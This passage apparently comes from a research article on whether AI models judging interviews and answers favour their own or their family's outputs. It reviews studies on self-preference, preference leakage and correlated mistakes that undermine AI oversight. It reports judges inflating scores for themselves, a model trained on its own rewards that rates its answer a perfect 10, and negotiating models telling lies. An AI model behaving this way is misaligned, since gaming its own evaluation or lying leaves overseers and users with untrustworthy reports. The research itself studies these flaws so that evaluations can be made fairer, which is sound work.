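Both experiments compare each judge only with the other judges. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so some judges may have been right to rate their own answers highly. Each model answered each question only once, and each judge ranked each set of answers only once.

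Another way to control for differences in quality is to compare only answers that are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale.

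Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one from another model, once in each order. Yang and colleagues counted a choice only if the model picked its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the same judge picked a given answer both times when both answers came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of about 31 percentage points.

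Other models favoured their rivals' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, 23 points below the baseline of 42.2%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured their rivals and three were close to zero. The average self-preference across all 20 was only about 2 points.

Some of the low self-preference values reflect poor judging. Llama 3.2 3B had a self-preference of almost exactly zero, but it made a firm choice so rarely that there was little to measure. When one answer was clearly better, it picked that answer 51% of the time, about as often as chance. Among the 13 models that picked the better answer at least 80% of the time, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured their rivals by more than 8 points and three were in between.

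These results depend on the two models that decided which answers were equal. Their scores correlated at 0.66, so they often disagreed about small differences. Human experts checked 1,000 answers chosen because they were hard to separate, and agreed with the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable for difficult cases, but some of the pairs labelled equal were probably unequal.

Yang and colleagues' baseline seems unlikely to also remove a judge's general style preferences, although they say it does. Each pair of rivals can enter the baseline in either direction, so the baseline mostly measures how often the judge is consistent. If a judge favours bullet points and also writes them, that preference will still count as self-preference.

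### Scoring against a rubric

Interview judges score transcripts one at a time instead of ranking them. The judges in the medical study both ranked the answers and scored each one from 0 to 5, so the two methods can be compared. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other judges did, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own 0.75 points lower. The other published gaps fall between these two.

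Terra's result shows why a judge's general leniency has to be removed when measuring self-preference. Terra scored its own answers well below what the other judges gave them, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competitors. It is probably strict with everyone and less strict with itself. If it marked other models' answers down by 1.25 points, for example, its self-preference would be +0.5. The instructions allowed judges to rank answers differently from how they scored them, which may explain part of the mismatch.

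Averaging the gaps over all eight judges cancels out differences in leniency, because a lenient judge raises the gap for its own answers and lowers the gaps for the other models' answers by the same total amount. The average gap is about 0.17 points on the 0-to-5 scale, or 3% of its range. The average shift in rank was 17% of the possible range.

Some rubrics replace scores with a list of yes/no criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether such rubrics prevent self-preference. They began with criteria that a computer can check, so they could compare each judge's verdict with the correct one. One set came from IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as "no commas". The other came from LiveCodeBench, where each criterion is whether a program passes a given test.

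The measure uses only criteria that an answer fails. It divides the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passes answers from unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, so a judge that is equally lenient with all models also gets 1.

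On IFEval, 11 of 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. On the programming tasks, eight of the 12 had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20, but it judged 97% of these criteria correctly. When errors are that rare, a few more on its own programs can produce a very large ratio without raising its scores much. Differences in how hard the programs were to judge don't fully explain the ratio, which stayed between about 7 and 15 within each of three bands of difficulty.

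HealthBench is more like an interview. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria, some of which cover tone and communication. It has no automatic answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges from different families. For each judge, they calculated how far its score for a model differed from the majority's, then subtracted the judge's average difference over all models. This is almost the same calculation as at the start of this section.

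GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points higher than expected on a 100-point scale, and the small model Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points higher. For the other ten judges, the difference was between −2.1 and +2.6 points, and the average over all 12 was about +1.4. Five of the 12 scored themselves slightly lower than expected.

Even the two large bonuses may not be pure self-preference. GPT-5 also gave 2.5 extra points to Llama 4 Maverick and 2.0 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and marked down all three Gemma models, so it may use more of the scale than the majority does. Gemma 3 4B marked GPT-5 down by 12.5 points, so it may be bad at telling weak answers from strong ones, which would lead it to overrate weak answers whoever wrote them.

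Judges were also more prone to self-preference on negative criteria, where an answer loses points for meeting the criterion, and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals. They were less prone to it on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. The rubric for the invented physics interview is at risk of self-preference because its lowest level describes a failure (dropping a correct answer when the user insists).

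Not every study of rubric scoring finds self-preference. In Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, GPT-4o scored five chatbots, including itself, on conversations with simulated users who became increasingly hostile or evasive about something unethical. The written rubric covered respectful tone, ethical guidance, empathy and engagement, each from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5, which wasn't one of the five chatbots, then scored the same conversations. The published averages are enough to calculate GPT-4o's self-preference:

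| Mean score for whole conversations | GPT-4o as judge | Gemini 2.5 as judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.82 | 8.28 | −0.45 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.31 | 7.76 | −0.45 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.02 | 7.48 | −0.46 |
| Emotional-LLaMA 8B | 7.00 | 6.97 | 0.03 |
| Cosmo-3B | 4.34 | 2.89 | 1.44 |

GPT-4o's own gap is −0.45, and the average gap for the other four models is 0.14, which gives a self-preference of −0.59. Most of this comes from Cosmo-3B, a weak chatbot that Gemini scored much more harshly than GPT-4o did. Without Cosmo-3B, the self-preference is only −0.16. Llama 2 and Llama 3 are a more informative comparison because their scores from Gemini are closest to GPT-4o's, and their gaps are almost the same as GPT-4o's own.

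Deng and colleagues also had three people rate 70 of the conversations with the same rubric. GPT-4o's scores were no further above the human ratings for its own conversations than for the other chatbots', and the researchers report no evidence of a strong self-preference. This check could have missed a small bias, because 70 conversations leave only about 14 per chatbot if they were evenly divided, and GPT-4o's scores correlated only moderately with the human ratings, at 0.47 overall and 0.34 for ethical guidance.

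### Self-preference or guesswork?

A judge that got a question wrong may prefer its own answer to a correct one because it can't tell which is correct. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by repeating the experiments of four earlier studies with an additional control.

One study measured how strongly a judge preferred its own wrong or inferior answer to a better one. It then repeated the measurement with another model's answer in place of the judge's, keeping the better answer the same and making sure the replacement was also worse. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference, because the judge has no answer of its own to favour in the second comparison.

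On mathematics problems it had got wrong, Gemma 2 27B gave its own answer a 42.7% chance of being the better one, and gave other models' wrong answers a 41.3% chance. Controlling for this reduces its apparent bias from 42.7% to 1.4 percentage points. The rest is ordinary inability to judge the problem.

Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. Many judges showed no self-preference after the control, but others still showed a lot. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points, though this result is based on only 58 such answers. Roytburg and colleagues accept that some self-preference is real, but argue that earlier measurements often attributed it to the wrong models.

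On the news summaries from the 2024 study, the control reversed the result. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior summaries. The reversal is hard to interpret because the control matched summaries only on whether GPT-5 rated them worse than the rival summary, not on how much worse. If the other models' summaries were closer to the rival in quality, a fair judge would also favour them more.

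Guesswork also weakens the earlier argument about percentages that add up to more than 100%. Suppose GPT-4 correctly gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than Llama 2's, while Llama 2 can't tell them apart and gives its own 50%. The total is 120%, although neither model favours itself. This is plausible, because Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the order changed.

The medical rankings are better evidence that models favour their own answers. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. The other judges placed Qwen 3.8 27B's answers at about 7, so random ranking by Qwen would have moved them up and may explain its small bias. Random ranking can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's bias, because the other judges placed Sol's answers at about 4.7, already close to the random average, while Sol placed them at 1.7. The other judges placed Claude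 Opus 5's answers at about 2, so random ranking by Opus would have moved them down.

### Why the estimates differ

The studies ask judges to do different things and define quality differently, so their figures aren't estimates of a single number:

| Study | What the judge does | Standard of quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Chooses between two summaries | None | Each pair's preferences add up to more than 100% |
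| Ansari and colleagues, ranks | Ranks eight answers | Seven other judges | 1.22 of 7 possible places on average |
| Ansari and colleagues, scores | Scores answers from 0 to 5 | Seven other judges | About 0.17 points on average |
| Yang and colleagues | Chooses between two equal answers | Two outside judges | −23 to +31 points, about +2 on average |
| Pombal and colleagues, HealthBench | Checks yes/no criteria | Majority of five judges | −2 to +11 points out of 100, about +1.4 on average |
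| Roytburg and colleagues | Chooses between a worse and a better answer | Another model's worse answer | About a tenth of the original measure on average |
| Deng and colleagues | Scores from 1 to 10 | Gemini 2.5 and three people | No strong self-preference |

A small self-preference bonus can change a ranking when scores are close. In the medical study, five of the eight models had average scores between 4.08 and 4.33 out of 5, so a bonus of 0.17 points is enough to lift a model past several others. Pombal and colleagues compared judging formats directly on IFEval and found significantly more self-preference when judges chose between two answers than when they scored one answer, with or without separate criteria. An interview study that scores transcripts one at a time should therefore have less self-preference, but a small bonus can still change the order if the study ranks models by those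 scores.

It is less clear how much a rubric helps. When Ansari and colleagues removed the five criteria and asked 100 of the questions again, the bias was 1.26 places, much the same as before. This supports the conclusion that five broad criteria don't help when the judge ranks competing answers, which is narrower than their suggestion that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference.

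Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by giving more specific instructions to four judges that strongly favoured their own answers. They asked each judge to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices. But the IFEval and programming results show that the bias persists even when the criteria have a definite right answer, and few questions about a model's character have one.

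A more capable judge isn't necessarily fairer. Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that stronger models often show more self-preference, but their results show no clear relationship. Across their 20 models, the correlation between self-preference and the ability to spot a clearly better answer works out at only about 0.17. The claim has more support within a single model family. In Roytburg and colleagues' MMLU results, self-preference in the Qwen 2.5 series rose with every increase in size, from 2.8 points for the smallest model to 19.3 for the largest. A researcher can't predict a judge's bias from its general ability, so has to measure it.

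None of these experiments scored interviews for traits such as firmness under pressure, so any estimate of the effect's size there is an extrapolation. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average bonus in the medical scores would be about 0.3 points, GPT-5's on HealthBench about 0.4, and Gemma 3 4B's about 1. In the emotional-support study by Huang and colleagues, judges from five families differed by 1.44 points on the same conversations. Self-preference is usually a smaller problem than such differences between judges, but it always pushes a given judge's score for itself in the same direction, so repeating the interview doesn't average it out.

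## Why would a model misjudge its own interview?

Self-preference has four main possible causes. The judge may recognise its own text, find that text easy to predict, repeat the mistake that led to the answer, or react to being told that the answer is its own. Several of these can affect the same score. The right remedy depends on the cause. Removing names from a transcript helps only if the judge reacts to names, and rewriting it only if the judge reacts to style.

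### Recognition and predictability

Panickssery and colleagues argued that models favor their own text because they recognize it. They fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow task) to pick out their own summaries, and found that the better a model was at this, the more strongly it preferred those summaries. Pombal and colleagues also found a link between recognition and self-preference when judges check yes/no criteria.

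However, the fine-tuning may have changed more than the model's ability to recognise its own summaries. A model that has seen many examples of them may come to favour their style, whether or not it recognises them as its own. The self-preference may also be weaker than it first seemed, since the control that Roytburg and colleagues added reversed the apparent effect on those news summaries.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed a cause that doesn't require recognition in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a particular model:

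perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Perplexity is computed from the probability a model gave to each word that actually came next. If every word had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, and if every word had 1/20, it is 20. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it tends to generate words to which it assigns high probability.

Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the choices of judge models with those of people. The models' choices depended more on perplexity than people's did. This was true whether or not a pair included the judge's own answer, so the judges seemed to favour predictable text whoever wrote it. If so, barring a model from judging its own interview solves only part of the problem, because it will still overrate other models whose writing is predictable to it.

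Predictability is probably not the whole explanation. On programming tasks, Pombal and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity. Judges were still 1.48 times as likely to wrongly pass their own failures as those of unrelated models. If only predictability mattered, the ratio should be close to 1 among such predictable outputs. But predictability can still vary widely within that quarter, and the judge's own programs may have been the most predictable in it.

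### Repeating the same mistake

A reader of a forum post about Panickssery and colleagues' paper suggested a simpler mechanism. To grade an answer, a judge in effect has to answer the question itself and compare the two answers. A second copy of the same model will often reach the same conclusion, right or wrong. In the invented physics interview, a model that believes heavy balls fall faster in a vacuum would give that answer as the subject and mark it correct as the judge.

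The reader offered this as an intuition, without an experiment. Roytburg and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. On average, they found only a small difference between how much judges favoured their own wrong answers and how much they favoured other models' wrong answers. If judges mostly repeated their own mistakes, they should have favoured their own wrong answers much more.

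That comparison could understate the effect, because different models often make the same mistakes, and the other model's wrong answer may contain the error the judge would make. A better test would compare the judge's own wrong answer with two others, one with the same error and one with a different error. If the judge favours its own answer and the one with the same error equally, the cause is the error, not the authorship.

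### Being told who the author is

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. They gave ten models a list of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model chose the 20 most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. The models wrote no text of their own, so a judge had no wording to recognise. A simple classifier given only a selection still identified the model behind it 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

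The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one. Seven models gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores.

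Self-preference averaged near zero across the judges, but when the analysis let it differ between judges, it varied by roughly half a point around that average. A researcher who uses only one of these models as a judge therefore can't assume that its bias is zero.

Chae and colleagues take the blind result as evidence against the predictability explanation, since a model's own choices should be the most familiar to it. This test is weak because all the sentences came from one list and appeared in random order, so a model's own selection may not have been much more predictable to it than any other selection.

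In a second experiment, the prompt labelled each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". For each judge, the researchers paired 40 of its own selections with 40 from other models that it had scored almost equally in the blind test. The judge then scored every selection under both labels. On average, judges scored selections 0.43 points higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label, regardless of which model had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised scores for "own" and lowered them for "other", while Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for "own" and GPT-5.5 only lowered them for "other".

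The true author made almost no difference in this experiment (0.02 points). This was to be expected because the researchers had matched the pairs on the judge's own blind scores, which already included any bonus the judge gave itself.

The effect of a label depends on what the judge is scoring. Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals written by the ten models, after Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten them all in a similar style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

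These results seem to conflict with the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, in which attaching the models' names to the answers hardly changed the bias. Perhaps a model doesn't always connect its product name with itself, since much of its training text was written before the name existed, whereas "your own selection" clearly refers to the model. The medical judges also saw eight answers side by side, which may have made them rely less on the names.

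A model's name can also affect scores through its reputation. Chae and colleagues describe an experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which three commercial models judged blog posts labeled with true or false author names. The name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them. Names should therefore be removed from a transcript even when the judge had no part in the interview. The prompt also shouldn't tell the judge that it is reading "another model's interview", since Chae and colleagues' results suggest that this could lower the score.

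### What hiding names and rewriting can fix

| Possible cause | Hiding names | Rewriting by a third model | Using a different judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge recognises its own text | Helps little, since the style remains | Helps partly, since the content may identify the author | Removes it |
| Judge prefers predictable text | Doesn't help | May help | Removes the advantage for the judge's own text only |
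| Judge repeats the subject's mistake | Doesn't help | Doesn't help if the content stays the same | Helps unless both models make the mistake |
| Judge reacts to a stated author | Removes it if no other clues remain | Doesn't help if the label remains | Removes the "own" label, but other names can still matter |

Mahbub and Feng (2026) present "authorship obfuscation", which means disguising who wrote a text, as a way to reduce self-preference. This is harder for an interview than for a news summary, because the content of an interview can reveal the author. In DenialBench, for example, denials were typical of Qwen 3.5 models and rare in most others, so a flat denial is a clue to the author even when reworded.

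Rewriting can also remove what the judge is supposed to score. When a subject model apologises to the physics teacher and hedges its answer, the apology and the hedging are the evidence that it gave way. Making every transcript equally direct would make this model look firmer than it was. A researcher who rewrites transcripts should at least have judges score some of them in both versions, to see whether the traits still show after rewriting.

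### When the judge shares the subject's character

When a model judges an interview about its own character, the disposition that shaped its answers may also shape its idea of a good answer. Suppose a model gives way to the physics teacher because it was trained to treat deferring to experts as polite. As a judge, it may see the same retreat as open-mindedness and give it an 8. This can happen even if the model doesn't recognise the transcript, so hiding names or rewriting the transcript wouldn't prevent it.

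Judge models' trained views affect scores that should not depend on them. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models rated how persuasive arguments were. A bare assertion that agreed with a judge's training scored 6 to 7 out of 7, higher than a well-made argument for the opposite view, even when the judge was instructed to rate only the rhetoric. Fine-tuning a model on a fictional character reproduced the bias, which is good evidence that trained character can cause it.

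Zahraei and colleagues also found that judges often identified an argument as weak but still gave it a high score. A judge's explanation can therefore be reasonable even when its score is not, so anyone checking the judge's work should compare the two.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, studied ratings of inner experience. Six models each ran three times for ten cycles with no task and the freedom to do what they wanted. Some designed algorithms, while others wrote about their own nature. Szeider then swapped the models, so that a new model inherited the full history of a run and rated its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a mature human's). Every model rated all 18 histories, including its own:

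| Model giving the rating | Its own histories | Other models' histories | Lowest and highest average for any model's histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| o3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 to 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 1.0 to 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 3.7 to 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.3 | 5.7 | 1.0 to 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 to 8.3 |

Models that gave low ratings to their own histories mostly gave low ratings to the others too. The exceptions were o3 and Grok 4, which rated their own histories at 1 but gave Claude Sonnet 4's histories averages of 5.3 and 9.3, respectively. Different models' ratings correlated at only 0.23. The text still had some influence, since five of the six models gave Sonnet's histories their highest average rating, in one case tied with another model's.

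Self-preference, calculated from the published averages, ranges from −2.5 points for Grok 4 to +2.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and averages −0.3. There is no consistent bonus for a model's own histories, although each figure depends on only a few runs.

However, Szeider prompted each rater for "an honest self-report" and presented the inherited history as the rater's own past. GPT-5's low ratings may therefore reflect what it usually reports about itself more than how it would judge another model's transcript. The experiment probably overstates how much a judge's disposition would matter in a normal interview study.

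*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) covers a more usual judging task, in which models trained to have different characters scored the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges favoured stories by their own character or model family only slightly. Chae and colleagues' blind test is consistent with this. The average self-preference there was close to zero, even though a model probably uses much the same taste to choose story elements as to score them.

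A shared character may affect scores less for stories than for interviews, though. An interview may ask whether a model has feelings or should defer to its users, and developers often train their models to answer such questions in a particular way. That makes the persuasion experiment, which found a large effect, a closer comparison. We won't know how much a shared character raises a model's score for its own interview until someone tests it on interviews.

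A different judge removes the coincidence between the subject's disposition and the judge's, but it brings a disposition of its own. Suppose two models answer a question about their feelings. Model D says flatly that it has none, and model U says it doesn't know. Two outside judges score both answers for honesty:

| Invented scores for honesty (1 to 10) | Model D | Model U | Judge's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
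| Judge B, trained to deny having feelings | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Judge C, trained to express uncertainty | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |

No model scores itself here, yet which model scores higher depends on the judge. Correcting for leniency can't help, because both judges have the same mean score. The rubric is partly at fault because it doesn't specify what an honest answer to this question would be, so each judge applies its own standard. A rubric that scored only whether the answer was consistent with the model's other answers would leave less room for the judges to differ.

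A judge's disposition can also be a reason to trust its judgements. *EigenBench* (2025) ranks models by how well they follow a written set of values, and gives more weight to the judgements of models that rank highly. This assumes that models that follow the values are also better at recognising when others do, which is plausible when the values are clear. But if the values are vague and most of the judges are deferential, they may rank deferential models highly, which would give those models more influence and strengthen the original bias.

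### Does a model know itself better than a judge does?

The rule against self-judging may exclude information that only the subject model has. Garg cites two relevant findings. Binder and colleagues (2024) found that a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same data does. Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model explains its own internal workings better than other models do, including more capable ones. If a model can correctly predict that it would have backed down had the physics teacher insisted once more, it has information about its firmness that isn't in the transcript.

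But a model can supply this knowledge as evidence without also scoring it. A patient may be the only person who can feel the pain, but a clinician still applies the rating scale so that a 7 means the same for every patient. Binder and colleagues' result depends on the same separation, because the model made the prediction and its later behaviour determined whether the prediction was right.

An interview can use such knowledge in the same way. The researcher could ask the subject model whether it would still give its answer if the teacher insisted three more times, and then apply that pressure in fresh sessions. If the prediction is usually right, the judge can use it as evidence along with the other answers. This works only for behaviour, because a researcher has no comparable way to check a model's statement that it feels something.

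Scoring also requires knowledge that a model can't get by examining itself. To give itself a 7 for firmness, it has to apply the rubric the same way it would to other models' transcripts. And if it raised its score because of something it knew but hadn't mentioned in the interview, nobody could check that score against the transcript.

This reply is weaker if a model can't put what it knows into words, or if its training discourages it from doing so. A model trained to deny having feelings might deny them in free text but still reveal something in a numerical rating. The researcher can ask for the rating and report it as a self-report, as Anthropic does with its models' ratings of their own sentiment.

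So far, there is little reason to trust models' self-ratings over a judge's ratings. In Contreras's study, models' self-ratings hardly matched people's ratings of them. In Szeider's experiment, Grok 4's rating of its own experience went from 1 to 9.3 when it was given Claude Sonnet 4's histories instead of its own. The new histories may have changed Grok's state, since what a model computes depends on the text it has been given, but then the rating applies to its state in one conversation and not to a lasting trait.

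A model's scores for its own answers may also be too uniform to be useful. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, asked Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, what reward from 0 to 9 it would give its own answers. It gave a single number in 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those numbers were 9, so the scores can't distinguish most of those answers from one another. Zhong calls the work a toy project, and the prompt gave the model no criteria.

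Zhong then trained copies of the model using the scores they gave themselves as the reward. One learned to describe its own answer as complete and worthy of "a full Band 10/10".

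## Is a judge from the same family independent enough?

A rule that only bans self-judging still allows GPT-5.2 to score GPT-5. If their shared origins lead both models to favor the same kinds of answers, GPT-5.2 may give GPT-5 some of the extra credit it would give itself. Choosing a judge from another developer doesn't always solve the problem, because that judge may have generated some of the subject model's training data or may tend to make the same mistakes.

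### Training on a judge's text

Developers often train a new model, called the student, partly on answers written by an existing one. The student picks up some of the older model's style. If the older model later judges the student, it may give higher scores for that shared style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

Li and colleagues began with two models that had not yet been trained as assistants, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues then trained three copies of each starting model, one on each teacher's answers, so the copies differed only in their teacher. These student models answered questions from two standard tests, and each teacher judged which of two students had answered better.

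The measure compares how often a student wins when its own teacher is the judge with how often it wins when the rival's teacher is:

excess = (win rate with own teacher − mean of the two win rates) ÷ mean of the two win rates

preference leakage score = mean of the two students' excesses

Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its mean win rate is 50%, so its excess under GPT-4o is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. Gemini's student has the same excess under Gemini, so the score is also 20%.

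For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. But for GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%).

The score doesn't show which judge is biased. A win for one student is a loss for the other, so both excesses come from the same disagreement between the judges. Every comparison with a high score involved Gemini, so it may have been the only strongly biased judge. Alternatively, GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that each rates the other's student as highly as its own. In that case, replacing GPT-4o with Llama would add little independence, even though they come from different developers.

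Using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues also tried judges with weaker links to the teachers:

| Link between the judge and the student's teacher | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| They are the same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

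Judges from the teachers' own series still showed more than a third of the original effect, and judges from an older series showed about an eighth. But the older judges were also weaker, and a judge that often guesses moves win rates closer to 50%, which hides its preferences. This is only indirect evidence about judging within a family, because GPT-4 Turbo scored a student of GPT-4o rather than GPT-4o itself.

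The experiment is more direct evidence against relying on developers' names. A rule based on names would have let GPT-4o judge the Mistral model that had been trained on GPT-4o's answers. Such links are hard to check because most developers don't disclose their training data. The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' answers. They were right 30% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. A small classifier trained to identify the teacher picked the right one out of three 82% of the time.

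The effect grew with the share of training data that came from the judge, and no share was small enough to be safe. It was much weaker, at 5.2%, when students learned from the teachers' choices between ready-made answers instead of the teachers' own text. In a later test with a newer Gemini model as a judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was greater for writing tasks than for mathematics, which suggests it could be a problem for interviews.

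### Making the same mistakes

A judge may also favour a model it has no known link to, simply because both get the same things wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this by measuring how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models often agree just because both are right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond chance:

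similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will choose the same option about 65% of the time. If they agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or roughly 0.4. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The published measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its first choice.

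Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had been more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51%, compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model).

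All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, and this wasn't limited to models from the same family. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was generally weaker for the largest judges. This is likely because judges accept mistakes they would have made themselves, which can happen when they score unrelated models as well as when they score themselves.

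Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, replacing a judge with an equally capable one from another company will provide less independence over time. However, the models in the study are now old, and the researchers note that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

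The result doesn't apply directly to interviews, because a question such as how to treat a user who claims to be an expert has no answer key. The closest equivalent is an assumption about good behaviour that the judges share. In the invented physics interview, judges from four families might all treat an apology to the teacher as politeness and miss that the subject model has given in.

### Estimating same-family preference

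With several judges and many transcripts, a researcher can estimate same-family preference through a regression, which splits every score into parts:

score = transcript effect + judge effect + own-family effect + error

The transcript effect is how good the whole panel judges the transcript to be, and the judge effect is how lenient the judge is. The own-family effect applies only when the judge and the subject model belong to the same family. The error is the part of the score that these effects don't explain.

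Suppose the panel's scores put a GPT-5 transcript at 7, and GPT-5.2 usually scores half a point above the panel, so its expected score is 7.5. If GPT-5.2 gives the transcript 7.8, the extra 0.3 is either an own-family effect or error. Averaging over many transcripts tends to cancel random errors, leaving any consistent family bonus. This method extends the earlier self-preference measure, the difference between gaps, to any number of judges and families.

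Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, applied it to negotiations between 13 language models, such as a recruiter and a candidate agreeing on a job offer. Eight judges from six developers read the transcripts without the models' names. They rated each side's reputation, meaning how suitable it seemed for repeat business, and counted its lies. Four developers had models on both sides of the study:

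| Judges' family | Effect on reputation (scale from 0 to 1) | Effect on lies counted per message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | +0.013 | +0.063 |
| Grok | +0.002 | −0.078 |
| Gemini | +0.010 | +0.005 (not significant) |
| Claude | −0.013 | −0.034 |

A positive effect is favourable for reputation but unfavourable for lies. The GPT judges therefore rated GPT models' reputation slightly higher than expected but also scored them as telling more lies. The Claude judge did the opposite. A judge's bias on one trait is evidently a poor predictor of its bias on another, so a researcher has to check each trait in the rubric.

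Zhu and colleagues describe these effects as small. When they removed all same-family scores, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.96 for reputation and 0.95 for lies, and no model moved more than two places.

But some of the gaps between models are small too. GPT-5.2, the main judge of reputation, gave average scores of 0.641 to GPT-5 and 0.632 to Claude Opus 4.5. The difference of 0.009 is smaller than the bonus GPT judges usually give their own family. For lies, the effects are large even compared with the published rates. GPT-5, the main judge of lies, counted about 0.11 lies per message from Grok 4. The Grok judge counted 0.078 fewer lies per message in its own family than expected from the other judges' counts, so it would probably have made Grok 4 look much more honest.

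Three of the four family effects also include self-judging, because GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.5 were both judges and negotiators. Only the two Gemini judges never scored themselves, so their results are the study's clearest estimate of same-family preference. They show a bonus of 0.010 for reputation and no clear effect on lies.

### Results from other tests

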